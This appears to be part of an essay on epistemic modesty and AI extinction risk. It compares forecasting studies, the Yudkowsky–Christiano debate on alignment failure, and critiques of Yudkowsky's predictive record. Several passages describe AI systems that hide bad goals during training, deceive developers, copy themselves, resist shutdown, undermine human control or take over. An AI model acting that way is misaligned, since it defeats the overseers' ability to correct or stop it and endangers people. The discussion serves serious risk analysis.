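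Field gave participants one of four short readings at random, which could have provided clearer evidence of how knowledge affects opinions. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, but participants read for only a few minutes, which can't replace years of study.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute gave people with opposing views much longer to study each other's arguments. It reports recruiting 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, paid for the study. Its staff and others in effective altruism suggested the concerned participants. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median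 skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

From start to end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Debate caused little of this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because the public and policymakers had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

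Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant areas by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this in 2450.

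The two groups also started from different views of how the world works. The skeptics assumed that it usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group was more willing to follow such reasoning, and had in mind the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both views are reasonable, and neither group had specialist knowledge that could show which one fits AI.

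The participants found some questions whose answers would change their minds, but not by much. One was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 percentage points. The skeptics thought a positive finding very unlikely, but said it would raise their estimate about tenfold, to 1 percent. The break-ins of July 2026 demonstrated abilities of the same general kind, though they don't show that an AI could survive attempts to switch it off.

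The groups agreed much more about the distant future. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a collapse in population or well-being, the skeptics put the chance of a terrible outcome at 30 percent and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. Some skeptics thought even a 1 percent risk of extinction by 2100 was high. Neither group considered AI safe in the long run, so a modest person choosing between them is partly choosing how urgently to act.

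Months of discussion in the larger tournament had also moved neither side much. Karger and colleagues think participants may have looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, which was easier to do because nobody could soon prove a forecast for 2100 wrong. Some participants blamed the format. They had debated mostly in written comments with anonymous teammates, who often took more than a week to reply and left hasty notes. But the 2023 study included video calls and far more contact, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

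By Lewis's standard, each side should have moved much further, as Adam and Beatrice should in their disagreement about the oak. An outsider who trusts both groups equally can average their estimates, but the result depends on the method. The mean of 20 and 0.12 percent is about 10 percent, while averaging the log odds gives 1.7 percent. Hardly any of the 22 participants would have given either figure as their own estimate.

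### Weighting the groups

A person who can't decide between the groups could give them equal weight. The estimates are 0.38 percent from the superforecasters, 3 percent from the tournament's AI experts, 5 percent from machine-learning authors and 25 percent from the safety leaders at the summit. Their arithmetic mean is about 8 percent, while averaging their log odds gives about 4 percent.

Removing one group can matter more than changing the rule:

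| Groups included | Arithmetic mean | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| Without the safety leaders | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Without the superforecasters | 11.0% | 7.5% |

The result of weighting groups equally depends on how people are divided into groups, so the method isn't neutral. The tournament's experts and the summit's attendees both came partly from effective altruism, so counting them separately gives that community extra influence. Someone else could combine them into one group, or add a group of economists. Weighting by the number of respondents is no better, since ESPAI's 1,321 answers would outweigh the rest simply because its organisers sent more emails.

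The average of the published figures also mixes two questions, because two of the groups estimated extinction alone and the other two estimated extinction or disempowerment. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's account of the 2023 study guessed that extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome from AI. If that ratio held for everyone, dividing the machine-learning authors' 5 percent and the safety leaders' 25 percent by five would give estimates of extinction alone and lower the mean of the four groups to about 2.3 percent. Multiplying the tournament's two figures by five would give estimates of extinction or disempowerment and raise the mean to about 12 percent.

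The 2026 panel avoids some of these problems because its members come from several professions and the institute asked them all the same question. Someone who defers to the panel and thinks slow and rapid progress equally likely would put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at around 6 percent. The panel is probably the best available choice for a modest person who wants to defer to one group rather than average several. But its members are still specialists in AI, and nobody has been able to check their long-range forecasts. The 6 percent is also not an estimate of extinction risk, since a catastrophe on that scale could leave billions of people alive.

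### Whether choosing a group is still deference

Before deferring, a person has to decide which experts are relevant to the question. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s wondering whether explosives could become vastly more powerful. Experts on explosives would mostly have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To defer to the right group, an outsider had to see that the question was about physics.

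People disagree about what kind of question the risk of extinction from AI is. Those who dismissed the risk in 2015 treated it mainly as a question about computer science. Many safety researchers see it as a question about how something more intelligent than people would behave. Superforecasters tend to ask how often such sudden changes happen in the world. Choosing between these views takes some of the judgement that epistemic modesty was supposed to make unnecessary.

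Lewis suggests two ways to choose between groups of experts without studying the whole subject. The first is to see whether members of one group change their minds after talking to the other. The second is to look for a third party that has heard both groups, as the American and German governments had when they acted on the physicists' view.

The results of these tests are mixed for AI. Hinton and Bengio moved toward the safety researchers' view, which favours a higher estimate than the superforecasters gave in 2022. But hardly anyone in the institute's two studies changed their mind after months of organised debate. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 heard from both sides and acknowledged the danger, but did not quantify it.

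Dividing the question into steps leaves almost all of the disagreement in place. Both groups in the 2023 study expected powerful AI by 2100, so a modest person can accept that step. But if the catastrophe requires powerful AI, the concerned group's figures imply about a 23 percent chance of catastrophe once it exists, while the skeptics' figures imply about 0.13 percent. The remaining disagreement is about how such an AI would behave and whether society could respond in time, and no profession has an established record of predicting either.

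Aryeh Englander, who was researching how to quantify these risks for a PhD, describes the same difficulty in *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*. He worries that safety researchers are self-selected and perhaps biased by their work, and that other AI researchers often haven't considered the arguments they reject. He put the chance of human-level AI within 10 to 40 years between 5 and 95 percent, and the chance that it would then cause a permanent catastrophe between 0.1 and 95 percent. Multiplying the ends of those ranges gives an overall risk between 0.005 and about 90 percent.

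In listing what would change his mind, Englander gives most weight to people who have relevant expertise and have clearly considered the case against their own position, especially if they disagree with their close associates. Another person at MIRI agreeing with Yudkowsky would hardly move him. By this standard, a safety researcher who puts the risk at 2 percent is more informative than one who puts it at 30 percent, and an AI pioneer who becomes alarmed is more informative than one who was always worried.

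He also looks for points that experts concede to the other side. He thinks many skeptics accept a lot of what worried researchers say, which is a large part of why his upper limits are so high. Two such concessions are LeCun's remark about the dangers of human-level language models and the skeptics' 90 percent probability of powerful AI by 2100. Concessions are useful because an outsider can often recognise one without being able to judge the argument around it.

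Englander's other standard, that an expert should have considered the opposing case, is harder to apply because believers and skeptics often think the other side has missed the point. The participants in the 2023 study could explain their opponents' arguments, which is a fairer test, but their estimates still differed by a factor of more than a hundred. We can use Englander's standard to rule out experts who haven't considered the opposing case, but not to choose between two groups that have.

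A person can rely less on private judgement by asking whether they would follow the same rule on other subjects. Someone who defers to safety researchers because they have studied the question most should be willing to defer to philosophers of religion about God. Someone who always trusts the nearest technical profession would have sided with the explosives experts in the early 1940s, and someone who trusted only superforecasters would have been badly surprised by AI's gold medal in 2025. These failures don't rule out any group, but each is a reason not to defer to one group alone.

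It also helps to decide how much weight to give each group before looking at the groups' estimates. Someone who tries several groups and keeps the one whose estimate feels right has used their own estimate to choose the experts, so the result is no more modest than the estimate they started with.

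## The case for near-certainty that alignment will fail, held against other safety researchers

Safety researchers worry more about AI than other experts do, but few of them are nearly certain of disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, are the best-known exceptions. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Neither this claim nor MIRI's estimate of more than 90 percent rules out government intervention. Even so, most other safety researchers rate humanity's chances much higher. Someone who defers to safety researchers must therefore decide how much weight to give a small minority of them.

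### Why they expect alignment to fail

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists about forty reasons to expect powerful AI to kill everyone. His standard for success is low. He would accept a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and would count alignment as solved if anyone survived. He thinks the problem is solvable in principle, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He expects failure because they have no such textbook and won't get enough attempts at alignment to learn what it would contain.

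The argument starts with training, in which developers score an AI's outputs and adjust the system so that it scores higher. This shapes what the AI does but doesn't determine what it will pursue in new situations. Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more of their genes, yet people don't try to pass on as many as possible. They want things that used to help, such as sex, and use contraception to have it without having children. MIRI gives the similar example of junk food, which satisfies a taste for sugar and fat that once led people to nourishing meals.

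Developers also can't determine an AI's goals by examining its internals. A system that shared its developers' aims might give the same answers in training as one that behaved well only until it could escape. More training would improve the second system's abilities without correcting its goals. Training penalises false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it doesn't penalise a wrong goal as long as the AI scores well while pursuing it. Yudkowsky therefore expects abilities to carry over to new situations more reliably than good intentions.

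Safety tests might miss the problem. Developers have to run them on systems too weak to do serious harm, since they can't let an AI kill its operators in order to train it not to. An AI with no chance of overpowering anyone has little reason to try, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do with a real chance. Yudkowsky also guesses that about half of the problems of superintelligence would first appear only after AIs had become able to deceive their developers. If so, people would have to find those problems in systems that might be hiding them.

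Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI capable of killing everybody, because nobody would survive a mistake and learn from it, as engineers usually do. A careful company couldn't take as long as it liked, because he expects five other groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. Building only weak, safe systems wouldn't protect anyone either, since a less careful rival would build a dangerous one. He thinks the company would need an AI that could stop all its rivals, for instance by destroying the world's advanced computer chips, and that any AI able to do this would itself be dangerous.

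### What Christiano accepts and rejects

Paul Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, replied in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. He agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He also agrees that no existing alignment plan is very likely to work without a lot of revision. His agreement on these points makes him much harder to dismiss than a critic who has never studied the danger.

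Christiano first objects that Yudkowsky often confuses the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing from earlier failures. He accepts only the first claim. He argues that researchers can build small models that go wrong in similar ways and test which remedies work. They can study deception the same way, and if they solve it, they can see the problems it would have hidden. He worries more that companies can sell useful AI without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time.

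Christiano also thinks evolution is a weak analogy because nobody was steering it, and he prefers the analogy of animal breeding. He thinks humans carefully bred to be friendly and accept correction would quite likely have those traits across the present range of human behaviour, though breeding might stop working for minds far beyond that range. He also thinks AI need not leap suddenly from weak to dangerous, since developers can keep training it as its abilities gradually grow. Yudkowsky expects sharp jumps that break many safeguards at once. If abilities grow smoothly, developers have more chances to notice a problem while it is still small.

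They also disagree about whether AI can help with alignment. Christiano expects that systems able to double the pace of AI research could also greatly speed up alignment research, and he points out that in almost every field, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Yudkowsky replies that people can't foresee all the consequences of a plan made by something smarter than they are. Christiano's point is convincing for proofs and repeatable experiments, but less so for a claim that an AI will stay loyal once it could safely betray its makers, because no harmless experiment tests exactly that.

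MIRI tried and failed to describe an AI that would let people shut it down, and Yudkowsky counts this among his reasons for pessimism. Christiano answers that MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve, so its failure is little evidence that the shutdown problem is hopeless. He concludes that Yudkowsky raises many good considerations but "makes confident assertions that are much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument".

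Others had reached similar conclusions on their own. One commenter had privately listed their disagreements when *AGI Ruin* appeared, and found that many of them matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked why the list had been private, and whether people were afraid to disagree until Christiano did. If people were afraid, published opinions understated how many disagreed with Yudkowsky.

### Imperfect concepts and a one-sided search

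Nuño Sempere, a forecaster in the group Samotsvety, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 10 percent and considers the risk important. But he thinks something has gone wrong when people treat catastrophe as nearly certain. He distrusts long chains of reasoning built on imperfect concepts, and gives the example of economists' argument that a land tax causes no waste because nobody can respond to it by making less land. The argument looks sound, but somebody has to measure what the land is worth, and this can bring the waste back.

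Ideas such as "superintelligence" and "goal" might fail in a similar way. Sempere notes that people developed many of the arguments before deep learning succeeded, with quite different kinds of AI in mind. He agrees that an arbitrarily intelligent machine would be very dangerous, but this doesn't show how dangerous the next few generations of AI will be.

Even modest doubts about the argument's concepts rule out near-certainty. Suppose someone thinks disaster is 99 percent likely if those concepts fit real AI systems and 10 percent likely if they don't. If she is 80 percent sure that they fit, her overall estimate should be 0.8 × 99 percent plus 0.2 × 10 percent, or about 81 percent. To reach 95 percent, she would have to be about 96 percent sure that they fit.

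Soares has argued that splitting a danger into many steps and multiplying their probabilities produces an estimate that is too low. He and Yudkowsky think it is survival that requires many things to go right. If it required five independent things, each with an even chance, humanity would have only a 3 percent chance. Christiano replies that some hopes are alternatives, so only one has to succeed. If researchers had five independent approaches, each with a 30 percent chance of working, there would be an 83 percent chance that at least one worked. Real approaches are not independent, and a single hidden flaw could defeat them all. Even so, people who agree that each approach will probably fail can disagree greatly about whether all of them will.

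The filter that Philip Trammell described leaves a community full of people who found the case convincing. Sempere's other objection is that this community spent years developing arguments for the danger, while nobody put comparable effort into arguments against it. A newcomer with a fresh objection therefore meets a prepared answer. The believers may win every such exchange without ever facing the best case the objectors could have built together.

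A colleague of Sempere's noted that defenders of evolution also have prepared answers to creationists, and those defenders are right. But near-certainty needs strong evidence, so a one-sided search would weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's case more than the case of someone who puts the risk at 10 percent.

### Why disagreement does not lower their estimate

In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers to judge the arguments for themselves and to treat explanations of the disagreement as an afterthought. They also argue that such disagreement is a sign of an immature field. Practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project, they say, would have agreed that global thermonuclear war risked a global catastrophe, whereas Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are divided about superintelligence.

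In most fields immaturity is reassuring, because people who don't understand atoms can't build an atomic bomb. AI is different, they argue, because companies can grow ever more capable systems without understanding how they work. They compare this to physicists growing nuclear bombs in the same way, whose disagreements about basic principles would reassure nobody as the explosions got larger.

This is a good reply to anyone who takes LeCun's dismissal as a reason to relax. But it doesn't support near-certainty, and Yudkowsky and Soares grant that disagreement alone does not prove their thesis. Someone might think the risk is 30 percent if the field is immature and 5 percent if it is mature. Learning for certain that it is immature would raise her estimate only to 30 percent. Immaturity would make failure nearly certain only if alignment, like building a rocket, required precise knowledge,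 and nobody had that knowledge. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether alignment is like that, and if the field is immature, Yudkowsky's confidence needs explaining as much as anyone else's does.

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had a long written debate about how much confidence a theory deserves before it has made successful predictions. Ngo asked what surprising predictions had come from Yudkowsky's theory that capable minds weigh outcomes and choose actions to bring about the ones they want. Yudkowsky answered that it predicted plenty of ordinary behaviour, such as people looking for another way to make money when a regulation blocks the first. Ngo thought these predictions were too obvious to show that the theory would hold for superintelligence. He said that very clever people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits what they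 already know.

Yudkowsky said that natural selection and humans were the only two major examples of general intelligence to learn from. People could reason from them as well as possible, or they could "claim to give up in great humble modesty" while relying on unstated theories of their own. He said he was adjusting his confidence and proceeding "instead of getting stuck in an infinite epistemic trap of self-doubt". He argued that a person lost in a forest should work out which way is north, but walk less confidently than someone with a map. Yet he put the chance that some unexpected "miracle" would save humanity below 10 percent, partly because he thought people were unprepared to take advantage of one.

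Some readers concluded that Yudkowsky blamed Ngo's objections on modest epistemology. The closest wording to this, that Ngo was "overly credulous about modest-epistemology norms", comes from a reader's summary of the debate. Its writer called the summary comically oversimplified, and neither Yudkowsky nor Ngo endorsed it. Another participant in the online discussion complained that Yudkowsky consistently gave this diagnosis, which the participant thought was clearly wrong.

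The diagnosis seems wrong if modesty means what Lewis means by it. Ngo asked Yudkowsky for evidence and never asked him to defer to anyone. He also said that he too was strongly against "humble ignorance". Yudkowsky's better complaint was that Ngo applied the standard selectively. Ngo had recommended an essay by Christiano on how quickly AI would advance, apparently without asking what its theories had predicted. If neither side's theory has passed such a test, both have reason to be less sure.

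### One researcher against four

Suppose five safety researchers have read the same arguments and are asked how likely everyone is to die if companies build superintelligence with present methods. One says 99 percent and the other four each say 20 percent. The figures are invented, but 20 percent is close to what safety leaders have typically given for broader kinds of catastrophe.

If the five are peers, each should give every answer equal weight. The arithmetic mean is (99 + 4 × 20)/5, or about 36 percent. Averaging the logarithms of their odds (99 to 1 for the pessimist and 1 to 4 for each of the others) gives odds of about 0.83 to 1, or 45 percent. So by either method, the pessimist should conclude that survival is more likely than not.

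She might object that her four colleagues learned from one another and are repeating one opinion. Counting all four as a single peer raises the mean to about 60 percent and the log-odds result to 83 percent, both still well short of 99. The same objection applies to her allies. If Soares agrees with Yudkowsky after years of working with him, his agreement adds little evidence.

To stay at 95 percent when averaging arithmetically, she would have to give her own answer about 95 percent of the total weight, or 75 times as much as each colleague's. If she averaged log odds instead, her answer would need about 72 percent of the weight, roughly ten times each colleague's share. Either way, she would no longer be treating them as peers. She could still publish 99 percent as her credence by her own lights, as Lewis recommends, but she couldn't hold it as her all-things-considered credence without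 claiming to be a far better judge than they are.

### What could justify giving the others so little weight

A pessimist isn't justified in discounting other safety researchers' judgment just because they disagree with her. Lewis's crank dismissed mathematicians because they rejected his conclusion, and anyone could defend any view that way. The pessimist needs a reason to discount her colleagues' judgment that would apply even if they agreed with her.

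One possible reason is that she has evidence they lack. Private knowledge about AI could make averaging fail, as it did with Lewis's two coins. Yudkowsky told Ngo that much of his knowledge came from long practice with simple ideas that apply in unexpected places, and that "trying to convey the real source of the knowledge feels doomed". Experts in many fields have intuitions they can't fully explain. But a researcher who had debated him thought that someone who understood these ideas well enough to be so confident would find them easier to explain.

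Christiano proposed testing whether the past twenty years had given Yudkowsky better intuitions. If they had, he should predict better than people without them, and Christiano offered to compete with him on any questions Yudkowsky chose. Hidden evidence is the most plausible justification for trusting one person over several able colleagues, but outsiders can accept that justification only from someone whose judgement has proved unusually good on questions they can check.

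Alternatively, the colleagues might share a bias. *AGI Ruin* describes the bright young scientist who takes on a hard problem, ignores the veterans' warnings, and becomes a cynical veteran after the problem proves harder than expected. In 1956, the founders of AI hoped to make significant progress on language and reasoning in a single summer. Yudkowsky argues that alignment has no such veterans because the first serious failure would kill everybody. He concludes that researchers should become as pessimistic now as they would predictably be later.

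This is a fair reason to lower a newcomer's hopes, but it works less well against Christiano, who already expects the current plans to need heavy revision. He also objects that Yudkowsky moves from pessimism about solving a problem easily to pessimism about solving it at all. Early AI researchers were wrong to expect major progress in the summer of 1956, but their successors eventually built machines that use language.

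Yudkowsky might also say that most safety researchers don't understand the problem. He doubted that the field was productive at all, and according to Christiano, he took other people's failure to write a document like *AGI Ruin* as a sign that they were unlikely to contribute. Christiano answered that the Alignment Research Center had published a report with at least ten difficulties of similar severity, about half of them missing from Yudkowsky's list. Christiano agrees that many safety projects avoid the hardest questions, so this criticism might justify discounting much of the field, but not Christiano himself. He also doubts that Yudkowsky could explain his opponents' views in a way they would recognise. If that is right, the pessimists have no clear advantage in understanding the disagreement.

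### How far Christiano has moved

On September 9, 2026, Christiano announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he warned of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He thought AI might take over AI research within months or years, and that progress could then be fast enough to produce superintelligence. Developers were training AI agents to earn as much reward as possible, and recent incidents had convinced him that this could lead agents to undermine human control. All things considered, he put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three.

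By November Christiano sounded more alarmed. He told an audience in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). This can be true at a probability well below half, since no single disease kills most people. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a stronger statement from the same lecture, that if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the result would be "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover".

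A few days later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and would be significantly higher if companies raced ahead without precautions (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). Constantin (2026) turned this into a single figure in the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. But Christiano's September figure of 4 percent is also proportionally closer to 10 than to 1, so the remark doesn't show that his estimate had more than doubled. He had become more worried about the pace of progress, though, and pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

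Christiano has come closest to Yudkowsky and Soares on what would happen if companies went ahead without better methods. In his September statement, he expects that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment. That is close to the thesis of their book, but "expect" may mean only that he thinks it more likely than not. He also writes that most people "could die" as a result, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares say everyone will.

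His coin-flip estimate is the best figure to compare with their near-certainty, because it also assumes that companies press ahead. If all four colleagues in the earlier example moved from 20 to 50 percent, the group's mean would rise from 36 to 60 percent and its log-odds average from 45 to 71 percent. The pessimist at 99 percent would then disagree with them less, but her odds would still be 99 times theirs, so she would still have to treat them as much worse judges than herself.

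Much of Christiano's change is about timing. In an older interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10 percent. He already thought the reduction would be larger if AI came soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds that, except for its timing, the future Christiano describes is remarkably close to what he might have described in 2016. Christiano's warning is strong evidence that a leading safety researcher considers the danger urgent, but much weaker evidence that he now accepts the arguments he rejected in 2022.

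Christiano and Yudkowsky still differ over whether AI can help solve alignment. Patel reports that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and hopes that AIs will find the solution as they improve. Yudkowsky thinks people would be unable to check such a solution before relying on it. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, so that they would be able to slow down later if the systems started to go wrong. Yudkowsky thinks a pause by the leading companies only postpones the deadline unless progress in chips and software stops everywhere.

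## How much weight the near-certain pessimists have earned by their record

Yudkowsky's intuitions would deserve more weight than those of several able colleagues if he had predicted better than they had. In an April 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" because humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment (Kraus, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, 2025). The post alarmed many readers although it contained few new arguments. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, suspected that they were simply deferring to Yudkowsky. That June, he argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that Yudkowsky's record did not justify that deference.

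Garfinkel thinks people should give Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk no more weight than that of any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. He still recommends reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and acknowledges that Yudkowsky never asked anyone to defer to him. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high.

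### Four early predictions

The oldest example is about nanotechnology, here meaning machines that can build things atom by atom. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive by 2010. He thought somebody would almost certainly misuse it and that it could destroy the planet, so he wanted superintelligence to arrive first. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which originally set out to build AGI itself.

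Yudkowsky forecast that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and it did not. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) held this against him, saying he had expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by that year. But he gave a date only for the technology, and allowed that civilisation might go through many wars and recoveries before extinction.

He was also very young. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives his birth date as September 1979, so he turned 20 that year. One critic of Garfinkel's essay compared the forecast to a silly high-school essay. Garfinkel replied that very few people that age decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone and then found an organisation to deal with it. The forecast is relevant because it resembles Yudkowsky's later warnings, but a guess he made at 19 or 20 is weak evidence about his judgement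 in his forties.

Yudkowsky's plan to build AGI is more damaging to his record. In 2001 he expected his small team to produce an AI that would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. His institute began designing a programming language called Flare for this project, and promised in the documentation that it would solve problems no other language could realistically handle. In 2005, when he was about 25, he still wrote as if a few brilliant programmers could build AGI using his latest theory.

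They did not build it, and Garfinkel knows of no promising later work that developed Yudkowsky's designs, though he admits he hadn't read some of the papers or had only skimmed them. Yudkowsky was forecasting the results of his own ideas, in the field where people now defer to him. When he told Ngo in 2021 that he could hardly convey the real source of his knowledge, he was asking for trust in insights that others couldn't check, even though his earlier insights had led nowhere after seeming just as compelling to him.

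In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would take off. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement finding a few deep insights and writing a program that could improve its own code. The program would need little computing power and would soon be able to take over the world. He argued partly from the size of the human genome, which fits in less than a gigabyte, and from the small difference in brain design that seems to separate people from chimpanzees. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and what Hanson called "content", roughly data.

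Huge amounts of both have since driven progress in AI, so Hanson's side looks better on this point. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project that now looks like a dead end, and neither man foresaw deep learning. Garfinkel writes that Yudkowsky thought economic output might rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week, but Garfinkel's footnote gives a milder version. Hanson had proposed the number, and Yudkowsky answered that it didn't sound right except for the last stage, after an AI had nanotechnology.

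The basement scenario now looks wrong, but the last stage could still be sudden. Christiano had argued for smoother progress, but in November 2026 he predicted that AI would soon advance very rapidly and might take over within 6 to 12 months (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). If that happens, Yudkowsky will have been right about the speed but wrong about how AI reached that point. Garfinkel later narrowed his criticism to the claim that the arguments of the 2000s had too many gaps to make anyone very confident of a sudden takeoff.

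Garfinkel's fourth example is that Yudkowsky treated the early arguments for AI risk as close to decisive. Yudkowsky recalls that his credence in doom was around 50 percent in the early 2010s. Garfinkel thinks the arguments couldn't support a figure that high, because most presentations of them assumed a sudden takeoff, which many researchers no longer find convincing.

This case shows the least of the four. No event has refuted the 50 percent figure, and it counts as a mistake only if the reader shares Garfinkel's opinion of the arguments. Still, it is odd that Yudkowsky became much more confident as the premise lost support. He later told a reporter that the chance of AI killing him was 99.5 percent, according to *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, a 2025 New York Times article. He may have had good reasons, such as the field's slow progress on alignment, but they have to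 justify the extra confidence without the old premise.

### What a list of misses can show

In the essay, Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He later explained that old papers and mailing lists had given him the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and that he used the examples that came to mind first. He had meant to argue for this pattern openly, but dropped the claim because he couldn't show that the examples were representative.

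He counts only the first two as clear failures. A perfectly calibrated person who was 95 percent sure of each prediction would miss about two in 40. At 70 percent, they would miss about two in seven. Yudkowsky described the nanotechnology date as "my own guess" and the AGI date as "probably" right, which suggests he was less than 95 percent sure. So the list shows that he has been badly wrong about matters he cared about, but not that he was wrong more often than his stated confidence implied.

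The list also lacks a comparison, since Garfinkel advises people to treat Yudkowsky like other thoughtful researchers but doesn't examine their records or claim a good one himself. Richard Ngo objected to this in the comments on the essay, arguing that the researchers without embarrassing predictions are mostly those who never made big claims, and that for people who break new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry".

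Other groups have since misjudged AI too. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated its progress in the 2022 tournament, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same when he scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts did somewhat better, and AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. These mistakes make Yudkowsky's early errors look less unusual. But the scored forecasts were about how fast AI would improve. Nobody has a comparable record on whether alignment will fail, so the other groups' mistakes are no reason to trust Yudkowsky more on that question.

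Garfinkel conceded part of this in reflections he posted after the discussion. He wrote that his main thesis was under-supported because he had hardly weighed the misses against Yudkowsky's early insights and long study of the subject. He thought he should have presented the essay as some evidence about how reliable Yudkowsky's estimates are. He also said he might remove another example, about theorems on rational choice, because other researchers had pointed out a more favourable reading of what Yudkowsky meant. He still believed that the record suggested a substantial bias toward dramatic, overconfident predictions. The AGI plan and the debate with Hanson support that, but they don't show how large the bias is.

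### Deferring on ideas and deferring on probabilities

Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought this mattered less than Garfinkel supposed. He argued that on big questions about the future, deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas deserve attention, because there are too many for anyone to examine them all. In his view, someone who picked out the danger of misaligned AI before almost anyone else has shown a rare ability to identify such ideas. He said most people underrate how rare this ability is, because an idea looks obvious once somebody else has had it.

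Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky is unusually innovative but denied that this makes his probabilities unusually good. The people in that discussion already took AI risk seriously and wanted to know whether the risk was closer to 5 percent or 99 percent. Garfinkel later gave the example that the inventor of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics deserves great credit but would not necessarily be the best judge of whether it is true. Inventors grow attached to their theories, and a person can also be early by believing something before the evidence justifies it. Those who first resisted an idea and later accepted it have at least shown that they can change their minds.

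Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed with Ngo about research but pointed out that funders need numbers. Work to prevent an extinction-level pandemic is useful in the long run only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. Shah used a 99.99 percent chance of AI doom, a figure he had heard secondhand was Yudkowsky's, which would make such work 10,000 times less valuable. The 99.5 percent that Yudkowsky gave the reporter would make it 200 times less valuable, and Shah's own estimate of less than 50 percent would reduce its value by less than half.

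Ngo answered that funders shouldn't put one person's probability into a sum like this. He would work out what to do under each serious worldview and divide the effort among them, so pandemic work would keep a share even if Yudkowsky's worldview had a lot of influence. This keeps a funder from betting everything on one theory. But the funder still has to decide how large each share should be, and a record of overconfidence is relevant to that choice. Shah noted that cutting a worldview's share from 50 to 30 percent moves a fifth of the budget.

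Ngo also proposed correcting Yudkowsky's estimates and then giving them considerable weight. In his example, Yudkowsky is 90 percent sure of the claims behind his research, while everyone else in the field gives them 10 percent. Ngo halves Yudkowsky's figure to 45 percent, gives it 30 percent of the weight, and gets about 20 percent, twice the others' estimate. We can apply the same method to extinction, supposing that Yudkowsky puts the risk at 99 percent and the others put it at 20. The result is about 29 percent, or 44 percent without the correction. Both figures are far below Yudkowsky's 99 percent, even though this method gives him much more influence than Garfinkel would.

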